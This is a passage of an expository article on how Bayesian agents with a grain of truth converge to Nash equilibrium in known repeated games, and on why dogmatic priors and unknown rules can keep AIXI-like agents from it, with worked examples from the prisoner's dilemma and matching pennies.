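If $R_t$ converges to a positive limit, the right-hand side eventually stays close to 1 for every $k$, except on continuations with small total probability. Agent $i$'s forecast of the entire future is then nearly right.

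The ratio $R_t$ converges. Under agent $i$'s own probabilities, the expected value of $R_{t+1}$ given the play so far is always $R_t$, and a non-negative quantity with this property converges with probability 1. Because of the grain of truth, any event with probability 1 under $P_i$ also has probability 1 under $P$, so the ratio converges in actual play too. It never exceeds $1/w_i$, and the set of plays on which it tends to zero has probability zero under $P$. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962, and game theorists call this the merging of beliefs with the truth.

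For example, suppose that an opponent always cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent gives this policy prior probability 0.1 and gives 0.9 to an opponent that flips a fair coin at every step. It predicts cooperation at the first step with probability 0.55, so after seeing cooperation, the ratio of the true probability to the agent's is 1/0.55, about 1.8. After ten rounds of cooperation the ratio is about 9.91, and it can never exceed 10. The agent now gives probability 0.99 to the opponent cooperating *forever*, which is a much stronger prediction than cooperation at the next step.

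The bound on the ratio also limits how often an agent's predictions can be badly wrong. If the opponents' policies are deterministic and their joint prior weight is $2^{-20}$, the product of the probabilities the agent gave to their actual actions never falls below $2^{-20}$. The agent can therefore give those actions a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

Those occasions can come arbitrarily late. Consider again two agents whose beliefs cover only the policies that cooperate until a set step or until the other agent defects. If one plans to defect at step 50, the other may be 99 per cent sure of cooperation at step 49 and wrong at step 50. After that it predicts perfectly. The agents can't tell from their own predictions whether they will be surprised again.

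Without a grain of truth, an agent may learn to predict the next step, but its beliefs may still fail to merge with the true distribution. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability 0.3 at every step, and the agent's prior is uniform over cooperation rates from 0 to 1. Its predicted probability of cooperation tends to 0.3. But the prior gives each exact rate probability zero, so the agent always gives probability zero to a long-run rate of exactly 0.3, even though this event has true probability 1.

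### Subjective equilibrium

Once predictions have merged, each agent plays optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about everything that will actually happen. (A policy that was optimal at the start remains optimal after every history to which the agent gave positive probability, so updating does not undo optimality.) Kalai and Lehrer call this state a subjective equilibrium. In its exact form, a profile of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, one for each agent, with beliefs $\pi_j^i$, is a subjective equilibrium if for every agent $i$

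1. $\pi_i$ maximises agent $i$'s expected discounted reward when its opponents play $\pi_j^i$, and
2. $P_i = P$.

In a subjective ε-equilibrium, $P_i$ only has to be ε-close to $P$ in the sense above. The condition $P_i = P$ does not constrain beliefs about histories with probability zero. An agent with wrong beliefs about these histories will keep them, because everything it observes agrees with its beliefs.

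Surprisingly, a subjective equilibrium leads to Nash equilibrium play under perfect monitoring. Kalai and Lehrer (1991) prove this in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, and their result covers approximate equilibria.

### Replacing what never happens

The idea is to construct a second profile of policies that produces the same play as the first and is a Nash equilibrium. In the second profile, each agent follows its original policy as long as every action so far had positive probability under the original policies. If agent $i$ takes an action that had zero probability under its original policy, every other agent $j$ switches to $\pi_j^i$, the policy that agent $i$ believed agent $j$ was following. If several agents deviate at the same step, the rest may do anything, because Nash equilibrium only concerns deviations by one agent.

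The two profiles produce the same play, since the agents switch only after actions that never occur. Now suppose that agent $i$ considers some other policy $\pi'$. Write $\tilde\sigma_i$ for the environment that agent $i$ believes it faces and $\sigma_i'$ for the one it faces in the second profile. Its opponents in the second profile react to a deviation exactly as it believed they would, so the two environments agree wherever agent $i$ could get by deviating alone. Therefore

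$$V_{\sigma_i'}^{\pi'} = V_{\tilde\sigma_i}^{\pi'} \leq V_{\tilde\sigma_i}^{\pi_i} = V_{\sigma_i'}^{\pi_i}$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_i$ is optimal given agent $i$'s beliefs. Agent $i$ therefore cannot gain by deviating, and since the same argument applies to every agent, the second profile is a Nash equilibrium.

When $P_i$ is only close to $P$, an agent may still be badly wrong about what follows an action it takes with probability one in a million, because such an error barely affects how close the two are. The construction therefore has to change the opponents' behaviour after some very unlikely actions as well as after impossible ones. This alters play only with small probability, so the theorem gives play that is ε-like that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, not identical to it.

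Perfect monitoring lets every agent see that someone has deviated and who it was. Without it, the opponents may be unable to make the switch, and the argument can fail. The agents also have to know the game, because an agent unsure of the rules may fear consequences that no opponent could bring about.

Independent beliefs matter for a similar reason. Suppose agent 1 believes that if it deviates, agents 2 and 3 will either both show heads forever or both show tails forever, with equal probability. Agents 2 and 3 can't match this belief with policies that randomise independently, because half the time they would show different sides in the first round after the deviation.

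*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents also converge, but to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including those that link its actions to other agents' actions.

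The difference shows in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent, with the same rewards as before. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability $c$, it expects $3c/4$ from cooperating and $1 - 3c/4$ from defecting. So it cooperates if $c > 2/3$, although defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's agents can't reason this way because they hold their beliefs about the opponents' current actions fixed when comparing their own actions.

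### False beliefs about punishment

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the replacement works. Suppose that agent 2 cooperates at every step, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 wrongly believes that agent 2 plays grim trigger, meaning that it would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. With a discount factor γ, agent 1 expects 3/4 from cooperating forever. If it defects, it expects 1 once and 1/4 at every later step, which is worth

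$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 1 + \gamma\cdot\tfrac14 = 1 - \tfrac34\gamma$$

Cooperation is at least as good if $3/4 \geq 1 - 3\gamma/4$, which means γ ≥ 1/3. If agent 1 is this patient, it cooperates forever. Agent 2 cooperates too, as agent 1 predicted, and agent 1 never finds out that it could have defected without punishment.

For γ = 0.9, the two options have these values for agent 1:

| Agent 1's policy | Value it believes | Actual value | Value after the replacement |
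|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always defect | 0.325 | 1 | 0.325 |

Agent 1's policy isn't a best response to agent 2's actual policy and falls short by 0.25 at every step. But if agent 2 also expects punishment, the replacement makes both agents grim-trigger players. Two such players are in an exact Nash equilibrium for γ ≥ 1/3, and they cooperate forever, as the real agents do.

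Agent 2's unconditional cooperation in this example can itself be Bayes-optimal. If agent 2 is sure that agent 1 would punish any defection forever, and regards any defection by agent 1 as a slip that will not be repeated, it does best to keep cooperating after each slip.

Agent 1 can fail to learn agent 2's policy even if it isn't sure of something false. Suppose that agent 1 gives probability $q$ to grim trigger and $1-q$ to the truth, unconditional cooperation. Defecting forever is then worth $1 - 3\gamma q/4$, so agent 1 cooperates if $q \geq 1/(3\gamma)$, which is about 0.37 for $\gamma = 0.9$. If it gives 60 per cent to the truth and 40 per cent to grim trigger, it will cooperate forever. Its probabilities will never change, because both policies predict the same play, so it never learns the truth despite having a large grain of truth in its prior. In this case, the replacement policy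 for agent 2 responds to a defection by punishing forever with probability 0.4 and forgiving forever otherwise.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If both had started out nearly certain that the other would always defect, they would have defected from the first step onward, and mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

### A dominant policy supplies the grain of truth

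The theorem requires each agent's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, even though its opponents are Bayesian agents with beliefs of the same kind. Wyeth and colleagues meet this requirement with ζ, the policy in the reflective class that dominates every other policy in the class. Every agent uses ζ as its belief about every opponent, so $\pi_j^i = \zeta$ whenever $j \neq i$.

Combining the known game with copies of ζ gives an environment that a program with the oracle can compute to any precision. By the tie-breaking method, this environment has an optimal policy in the reflective class, and each agent plays such a policy. Because ζ dominates everything in the class, including these policies, each agent's beliefs give positive weight to what its opponents actually do. The argument avoids circularity because ζ is an average over all the programs on the list, so it can be constructed before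 any agent's policy is chosen. The agents' optimal policies then turn out to be on the list as well.

All of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions now hold, so for any computable infinitely repeated game and every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which these agents play ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium. Each agent maximises its expected reward and does not explore just for the sake of exploring.

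Because the class is so general, the guarantee is weak in the short run. If ζ favours short programs and an opponent's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, that opponent's weight is only about $2^{-1000}$. Even if the opponent is deterministic, the bound above allows about a thousand bad predictions.

This theorem repairs a claim in the 2016 paper, where Leike and colleagues wrote that convergence in repeated games follows immediately from their solution to the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, point out that the earlier paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of policies the result needs. The 2016 mixture is over environments, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's conditions require separate beliefs about each opponent's policy, combined with a game the agent already knows.

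The 2016 paper also stated that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that this isn't necessary, because an agent that uses ζ learns to predict any opponent in the reflective class, Bayesian or not. The outcome may not be an equilibrium unless the others play optimally given their beliefs, but no agent has to know that they do.

Leike and colleagues wrote that each agent's policy eventually becomes an ε-best response, whereas Wyeth and colleagues claim only that play comes to resemble the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem supports only the second claim. The theorem applies to the prisoner's dilemma above, but agent 1's policy there is never an ε-best response for ε below 0.25.

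### How maximising agents come to randomise

In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players randomise. But an agent that maximises expected reward never needs to randomise, because it always has an optimal deterministic policy, so it is puzzling that such agents would converge to this equilibrium.

In matching pennies, two deterministic agents couldn't both be in the reflective class and play optimally. If they were, each would come to predict the other's choices almost perfectly, since ζ gives weight to both policies. The first player would try to match the second's penny, and the second would predict this and show the other side. One of them would always be losing rounds that it knew how to win, so it wouldn't be playing optimally. Wyeth and colleagues resolve this by noting that the deterministic optimal policies may lie outside the class. The optimal policies inside it randomise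 at ties, with probabilities that the oracle sets.

A simple case shows how the odds can produce the very ties that make the agents randomise. Suppose that both agents care only about the next round. Agent 1 wants to match, and it gives probability $w$ to agent 2's true policy, which shows heads with probability $s$ in this round. It gives the rest to policies that show heads with an average probability of $a$. Agent 1 is indifferent if

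$$w\,s + (1-w)\,a = \tfrac12$$

With $w = 0.9$ and $a = 0.3$, this gives $s \approx 0.52$. If agent 2 is also indifferent, the oracle can make it show heads with probability $s$, which exactly offsets agent 1's mistaken belief that its opponent might favour tails. Neither agent has to aim for this value. As in the one-shot game, it is the only consistent one, because a higher $s$ would make agent 2 always show tails and a lower $s$ would make it always show heads.

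Early in the game, agent 2 may be unable to make agent 1 indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose that agent 1 gives agent 2's true policy a weight of $w = 0.3$, that the other policies show heads with an average probability of $a = 0.1$, and that agent 2 already predicts agent 1 correctly. Agent 1 then gives heads a probability of at most 0.37, so it shows tails, and agent 2 wins by showing heads. Agent 1 updates by Bayes' rule, which raises $w$ to about 0.81. If the other policies still average 0.1, agent 2 can now make agent 1 indifferent by showing heads 59 per cent of the time. After that, agent 1's prediction is exactly 1/2 in every round in which it randomises. Since its predictions merge with the truth, agent 2's actual probability of showing heads in those rounds must also tend to 1/2.

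The agents therefore arrive at equilibrium play over time. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason why a Bayesian player should begin with it. They give the example of rock, paper, scissors against someone who has usually chosen rock, where a Bayesian player would naturally choose paper rather than randomise evenly.

Wyeth and colleagues state that in repeated matching pennies, the agents approximately play the 50–50 equilibrium when the discount factor is close to 0. The exact equilibrium is 50–50 at any discount factor, but the theorem only gives an approximate equilibrium, and how close that is to 50–50 play can depend on the discount factor.

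Suppose that both agents have discount factor γ and are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. Either can secure a value of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin forever, so each has a value of at least 1/2 − ε. Since the two values sum to 1, neither exceeds 1/2 + ε, and the best response of either is worth at most 1/2 + 2ε. If agent 2 shows heads with probability $q$ in the current round, agent 1 can choose the likelier side now and toss fair coins afterwards, which is worth $1/2 + (1-\gamma)\,|q - 1/2|$. Therefore

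$$|q - \tfrac12| \leq \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With ε = 0.001, the odds must be within about 0.002 of even for γ = 0.1, and within 0.02 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.999 the bound is 2, which any $q$ satisfies. Agents this patient lose so little from one badly played round that they can play it completely predictably and still be in an approximate equilibrium.

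## Why Bayes-optimal agents can miss equilibrium in unknown games

Kalai and Lehrer's agents know the game and only have to learn how the others play. An agent that doesn't know the game must also learn its rules, and it can hold wrong beliefs about them that no amount of play will correct. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayes-optimal agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The agents stay far from equilibrium forever, even though both their priors contain a grain of truth.

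### What a Bayesian agent learns

An agent that predicts with the mixture $\bar\xi$ over the reflective class does learn a great deal. Suppose the true environment μ is in the class and the agent follows some policy π. Then with probability 1

$$V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_{\bar\xi}^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty$$

On-policy value convergence means that the agent's forecast of its own future reward becomes correct. Leike and colleagues take this property from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI.

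Beliefs merge here as they do in known games, because $\bar\xi$ dominates μ. Values lie between 0 and 1, so if two forecasts never differ by more than δ on the probability of any event, the values under them differ by at most δ.

Both terms of the formula contain the same policy π, the one the agent follows. The mixture's value for another policy π′ can stay wrong forever, yet the agent has to compare π with such alternatives in order to choose. If it overestimates an alternative, it will eventually switch to it, and the rewards will correct the estimate. The errors that last are underestimates, because they give the agent no reason to switch and it therefore never sees the evidence that would correct them.

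### Why exploration stops

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in each environment, the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value tends to 0. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the steps so far tends to 0, which allows the agent to keep experimenting, but ever more rarely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave these definitions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

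The computer scientist Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and again in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). His result covers every Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, states the theorem for any class that includes the computable environments, so it applies to the reflective class too. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

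A small example shows how this happens. Action α pays 1/2 at every step. Action β pays 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that β never pays, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ (These weights come from an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020).) Let the discount factor be 0.9. If a trial of β succeeds, the agent gets 1 forever. If it fails, the agent gets 0 once and then goes back to 1/2. A single trial is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

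$$p + (1-p)\cdot 0.9\cdot\tfrac12 > \tfrac12$$

which means $p > 1/11$. At step 0 the chance is 1/4, so the agent does better to try β at some point than never to try it. Suppose a trial has failed at step $m$. The chance that β pays at a later step $n$ is then

$$\frac{1}{m+3}\Big(1 - \frac{m+2}{n+2}\Big)$$

which is always below $1/(m+3)$. After a failure at step 8 or later, the chance is below 1/11 at every future step, and no series of further trials is worth its cost either. The agent therefore tries β at most nine times in its whole life. If β begins to pay after the last trial, the agent goes on collecting 1/2 while 1 is available.

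In the example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the agent makes no further trials after one at step 100 or later. Its prior is not unusual in either case. The agent is also right to stop, by its own estimate. If its last trial was at step 8, its prior gave only a 5 per cent probability that β would start giving rewards after that step.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, however clever, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof uses two environments that the agent can't tell apart.

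In an environment where "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0, with γ = 0.9, a policy about to play "down" three times in a row has a value of at most $0.9^3 \times 0.5$, about 0.36. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never does it again. Now suppose the environment is changed so that, after step $T$, once "down" is played three times in a row, the third "down" and every later one pay 1. The policy never triggers the new reward, so it receives the same percepts and acts as before, with a value of at most 0.5, while playing "down" forever would be worth 0.81.

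The step $T$ exists because the policy is deterministic. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that does meet the strong criterion if its effective horizon stays bounded, but that agent is not computable.

Lattimore and Hutter find that results for the weak criterion depend on the discount function. Under geometric discounting, they construct an incomputable agent that meets the criterion by adding bursts of exploration to a design like AIXI's. If the weights are $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, so that the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy meets the criterion, because exploration deep enough to matter takes up too large a share of the agent's life.

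### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's theorem shows that, for a given prior, there is an environment in which the agent fails. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes the agent stick to a given policy.

Let π be any deterministic policy that a program can compute, let ξ be a mixture that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, and let ε be a small positive number. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent's actions agree with π. From the first action that differs, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Now mix the two:

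$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture ξ′ still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, at least ε/2 times what it had before. If the agent had a grain of truth under ξ, it still has one under ξ′. (The two coefficients add up to less than 1, but only their ratio matters for the agent's choices.)

Suppose that the agent has followed π so far and that $h$ is its history. Since ν and ξ give this history the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their odds where they started:

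$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h)}{w(\xi\mid h)} = \frac{\frac12\,\nu(h)}{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h)$ and $w(\xi \mid h)$ are the agent's probabilities for the two parts of its mixture, which come to $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$. If the agent continues with π, both parts promise the same rewards, so the value is the one that ξ gives, $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it takes any other action, it expects nothing from the ν part and at most 1 from the ξ part, so the value is at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, which is less than ε. The agent therefore never leaves π as long as

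$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$$

An agent may abandon its routine only if it comes to expect less than about ε from following it, because it then has little to lose.

The routine can be poor. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct guess. If π gets only every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3, well above a small ε. An AIXI agent with the matching dogmatic prior then follows π forever and does worse than random guessing. Similarly, AIXI can keep playing one arm of a row of slot machines forever, as long as that arm pays something.

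The agent keeps learning inside the ξ part of its mixture. It discards wrong hypotheses about what follows the actions it takes, and its forecasts of its own rewards become accurate. But ν copies ξ along the agent's path, so this evidence supports both equally, and the odds between them are still 1 to ε after a million steps.

### Two agents that never leave their routines

Leike and colleagues apply this construction to matching pennies. Agent 1 wins a round if the pennies match, and agent 2 wins if they don't. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Neither agent knows that it is playing matching pennies, that the game repeats, or that another player exists. Agent 1's routine is to repeat α, α, β, and agent 2's is to always play α. Agent 1 therefore wins two rounds in three, so the agents' average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3.

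With geometric discounting, each agent's value depends on where it is in the cycle. If the next three rewards are $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and then repeat, the value is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2)}{1-\gamma^3}$$

For γ = 0.9 this gives the following values before each round of the cycle:

| Round | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Agent 1's reward | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's reward | Agent 2's value |
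|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | α | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | α | α | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | β | α | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.37 |

A best response would earn 1 in every round. Agent 1 could achieve this by always playing α, and agent 2 by playing β, β, α in time with agent 1's cycle. Agent 2 therefore falls short of its best response by at least 0.63 at every step, so the two are never in an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε up to 0.63.

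Suppose each agent has a dogmatic prior for its own routine, with 90 per cent of its belief on the environment in which any departure brings zero reward forever (ε = 1/9 in the formula above). Departing is then worth at most 0.1, even if the agent is sure it would win every round without the penalty. Agent 1's routine is always worth at least 0.63 and agent 2's at least 0.30, so both agents maximise their expected reward by keeping to their routines.

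The belief in the penalty could be much weaker and still rule out a departure. Just over 70 per cent is enough for agent 2, and 37 per cent is enough for agent 1.

These are the agents' actual values, which their forecasts only approach over time. Early on, an agent's forecast for its routine depends on the mixture ξ it started with and could be lower than the actual value. Leike and colleagues therefore choose ε last. Every forecast is positive, and the forecasts settle near 2/3 and 1/3, so some positive ε lies below all of them.

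One departure from the cycle could lead either agent to refute its belief in the penalty. If agent 2 plays β in round 1 of the cycle, it wins a reward of 1, which has probability zero if the penalty exists. If it plays β in round 3, agent 1 plays β too, and the reward of 0 looks like the start of the penalty. But if the penalty has begun, agent 2's actions no longer affect its reward, so its choices depend only on its other hypotheses, and its next win refutes the penalty. Neither agent departs, because each expects to lose nearly all its future reward by doing so.

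If agent 2 knew the rules, it would abandon its routine, because tossing a fair coin secures 1/2 and the routine never gives more than 0.37. In a known game, agent 2's prior could not include the penalty it expects, because no opponent could carry out that penalty.

Leike and colleagues write that this kind of failure occurs in environments where one wrong action can mean a permanent loss. But it also occurs in their own example, matching pennies, which has no permanent losses, since a player who has lost a thousand rounds can win all the rest. It is enough that the agent's class includes environments with permanent losses and that its prior gives them significant weight. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the main obstacle to convergence for Bayesian players in general games is that players may believe exploration is too dangerous.

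### Are such priors contrived?

A dogmatic prior is an odd choice because it puts most of the agent's belief, without evidence, on an environment tailored to one arbitrary routine. Leike and Hutter agree that the priors they construct should count as unnatural, but they also show that it is hard to turn this judgement into a rule.

AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and program length depends on the programming language. When an agent predicts a computable sequence without acting on it, switching languages changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. A dogmatic prior amounts to a language in which the environment ν has an extremely short program, and with such a language AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent could.

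Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary language doesn't exclude strange languages either. Running programs of the ordinary language in the dogmatic one takes only $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, which is 4 bits for ε = 1/9. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary language, the routine π and the number ε, and a routine such as "always play α" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also point out that the rule only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary language. They mention that Markus Müller tried to find a natural language by averaging over all languages according to how easily each simulates the others, but the average he needed does not exist.

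Still, a prior without such a slant would weaken the trap in matching pennies. A program that gives a payoff of 0 forever after the first departure is about as long as one that gives 1 forever after it. Suppose agent 2 gives each a probability of 45 per cent, with 10 per cent for everything else. A departure is then worth between 0.45 and 0.55, which is more than agent 2's routine ever offers, so it departs at once. Agent 1, whose routine is worth at least 0.63, would not depart at first, but agent 2's departure ends the play agent 1 benefited from. A symmetrical prior of this kind undoes this example by leading the agent with low payoffs to depart, but it doesn't guarantee equilibrium.

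Another response is to restrict the class of environments instead of the prior. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their results for the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can always get back to any situation it has left. If the agent's effective horizon also grows without bound, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. No mistake is permanent in these environments, and as the horizon grows, the reward the agent gives up to run a test becomes smaller relative to the future reward it considers.

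Games don't fit into this class. For example, a grim-trigger opponent in the prisoner's dilemma makes the loss from a single defection permanent. An agent that ruled out all such losses in advance would have no grain of truth when it met this opponent.

Some environments contain irreversible disasters, and an agent that tests everything will find them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argues that asymptotic optimality dooms an agent for this reason. On this view, a Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring is behaving sensibly given its beliefs. It can still miss equilibrium, though, because a Nash equilibrium depends on what would actually happen if the agent acted differently.

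The matching pennies example shows that a grain of truth and Bayes-optimal play don't guarantee convergence when the game is unknown. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence result about Bayesian agents in unknown games is possible without further assumptions on the prior.

Orseau's theorem also implies that no assumption on the prior alone can guarantee convergence to a best response in every unknown game, as long as the prior covers the whole class. A game can give one agent percepts that don't depend on the other agents' actions. The single-agent environment in which a given prior fails is therefore also a game, and in that game the agent's policy does not converge to a best response.

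Neither result shows that agents with a simple, unslanted prior would get stuck in matching pennies or any other ordinary game. The example uses a prior designed to keep the agent in a particular routine, and Orseau's environment is designed to make a particular prior fail. There is no agreed definition of a natural prior, so whether agents with natural priors get stuck can't yet be stated as a theorem. Leike concludes in his thesis that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of prior, until someone finds new arguments for its optimality.

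Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones must exploit what it knows before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior when the prior matters most. An agent could overcome this by sometimes taking actions its own beliefs rate as inferior, as Thompson sampling does by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random.

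## The difference between subjective and Nash equilibrium

The two agents stuck in matching pennies end up very close to a subjective equilibrium. Each plays optimally given its beliefs, and its predictions of what it will actually observe become accurate. In a known repeated game, Kalai and Lehrer could turn such a state into a Nash equilibrium with the same play by having each agent's opponents react to a deviation as the agent expected. This doesn't work when the agents don't know the rules of matching pennies, because they expect a punishment that no opponent could carry out.

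A subjective equilibrium has the same play as some Nash equilibrium if the opponents could react to each agent's deviations as that agent expects, for all agents at once. Unknown payoffs, hidden actions, and beliefs that opponents' strategies are correlated can each make this impossible.

### A payoff that an agent can always secure

No Nash equilibrium produces the play in the counterexample, where agent 1 repeats α, α, β and agent 2 always plays α. Agent 2 wins one round in three, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its value at the start of each cycle is 0.30. If it tossed a fair coin at every step instead, the pennies would differ with probability 1/2 each time, however agent 1 reacted, and agent 2's value would be 1/2. Agent 2's policy is therefore not a best response to any policy of agent 1 that produces this play.

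No Nash equilibrium is close to the actual play. If the probability of every event under an equilibrium were within 0.1 of its probability under the actual play, agent 2's value at the start of a cycle would be at most 0.40, and agent 2 could gain 0.10 by tossing a coin.

The failure in matching pennies is stronger than the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent cooperated forever because it wrongly feared grim trigger. That agent's policy was not a best response either, but some Nash equilibrium had the same play. The examples differ because the highest value an agent can secure, whatever its opponent does, is 1/4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1/2 in matching pennies.

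For two agents that see each other's actions, a simple test shows whether a deterministic sequence of play belongs to a Nash equilibrium. Let $s_i$ be the value that agent $i$ can secure, and let $d_i$ be the most it could get in the current round by changing its action. Under geometric discounting, the sequence belongs to a Nash equilibrium exactly when at every step each agent's value $V_i$ satisfies

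$$V_i \geq (1-\gamma)\,d_i + \gamma\,s_i$$

If the condition fails, agent $i$ gains by deviating once and then securing $s_i$. If it always holds for both agents, each can be deterred from deviating by the threat of being held to its $s_i$ forever afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the condition holds for cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, whose value is 0.75 while the right-hand side is 0.325. It fails for agent 2 at the start of a cycle in matching pennies, where the value is 0.30 and the right-hand side is 0.55.

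Knowing the payoffs matters because it limits what an agent can believe. An agent that knows the rules of matching pennies may be completely wrong about its opponent, but it still expects 1/2 from tossing a coin, since a coin toss averages 1/2 against every opponent. So it never settles for a policy from which it expects less, and as its forecasts become accurate, its actual value can't stay well below 1/2. An agent that doesn't know the rules can believe that tossing a coin would earn it nothing.

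In this counterexample, subjective and Nash equilibrium differ only because the agents don't know the payoffs. Each agent observes only its own reward, but if it knew the payoffs, it could infer the other's penny from its reward and its own action. And since each agent has just one opponent, it can't hold mistaken beliefs about how several opponents coordinate.

### When agents cannot see who did what

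Suppose agent 1 chooses at every step between a safe action and a bet. The safe action pays 1/2 and reveals nothing. The bet pays 1 if agent 2 plays α and 0 if it plays β. Agent 2 gets 1 for playing α and 0 for β, whatever agent 1 does, so it always plays α. Agent 1 knows its own payoffs but not agent 2's, and it believes that agent 2 always plays β. It therefore plays safe forever, and nothing it sees contradicts its belief. In every Nash equilibrium, agent 2 plays α and agent 1 bets, so no Nash equilibrium produces this play. If agent 1 could see agent 2's actions, it would discover its mistake at the first step.

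*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, studies a similar gap for players who know the rules of the game and see how each round turns out. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about situations that arise in play but may be wrong about situations that never do. This is close to Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Levine applied it to general games played in sequence, where new problems arise once there are three players.

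One such problem comes up when a player can't tell who deviated. In a simplified version of a three-player game that Fudenberg and Levine discuss, agents 1 and 2 each choose at the first step whether to stay or leave. If both stay, each gets a reward of 1/3 at every later step. If either leaves, an alarm rings, and agent 3 picks one of the two to get 1 at every later step while the other gets 0. Agent 3 hears the alarm but doesn't know who left, and its own reward is the same whatever it does.

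Agent 1 believes that agent 3 would pick agent 2, while agent 2 believes that agent 3 would pick agent 1. Both therefore stay, and agent 3 never has to choose. But agent 3 actually has a single policy, which would pick agent 1 with some probability $p$. Leaving is then worth $p$ to agent 1 and $1-p$ to agent 2. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so at least one of the two agents would gain by leaving. Therefore, no Nash equilibrium has both of them staying.

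Each belief describes something agent 3 could do, but agent 3 can't do both. If it could see who had left, it could always pick the other agent, and then both agents would be right to stay.

### Beliefs that link the opponents

The next example has known payoffs and visible actions. At the first step, agent 1 either stays out and gets a reward of 0.6 at every later step, or goes in. If it goes in, agents 2 and 3 each show heads or tails at the second step, and agent 1 simultaneously bets either that they won't both show tails or that they won't both show heads. If agent 1 wins the bet, it gets 1 at every later step; otherwise it gets 0. The other two agents' rewards don't depend on anyone's actions.

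Suppose agent 1 believes the other two follow the same custom but doesn't know which. It thinks they will both show heads with probability 1/2 and both show tails with probability 1/2. It therefore expects either bet to win half the time, so it stays out and never finds out whether its belief was right.

Agents 2 and 3 can't behave in this way if they randomise independently. If they show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the two bets lose with probabilities $(1-p)(1-q)$ and $pq$. The product of these is

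$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q) \leq \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$$

so at least one of them is no more than 1/4. One bet therefore wins at least 3/4 of the time, and in every Nash equilibrium agent 1 goes in.

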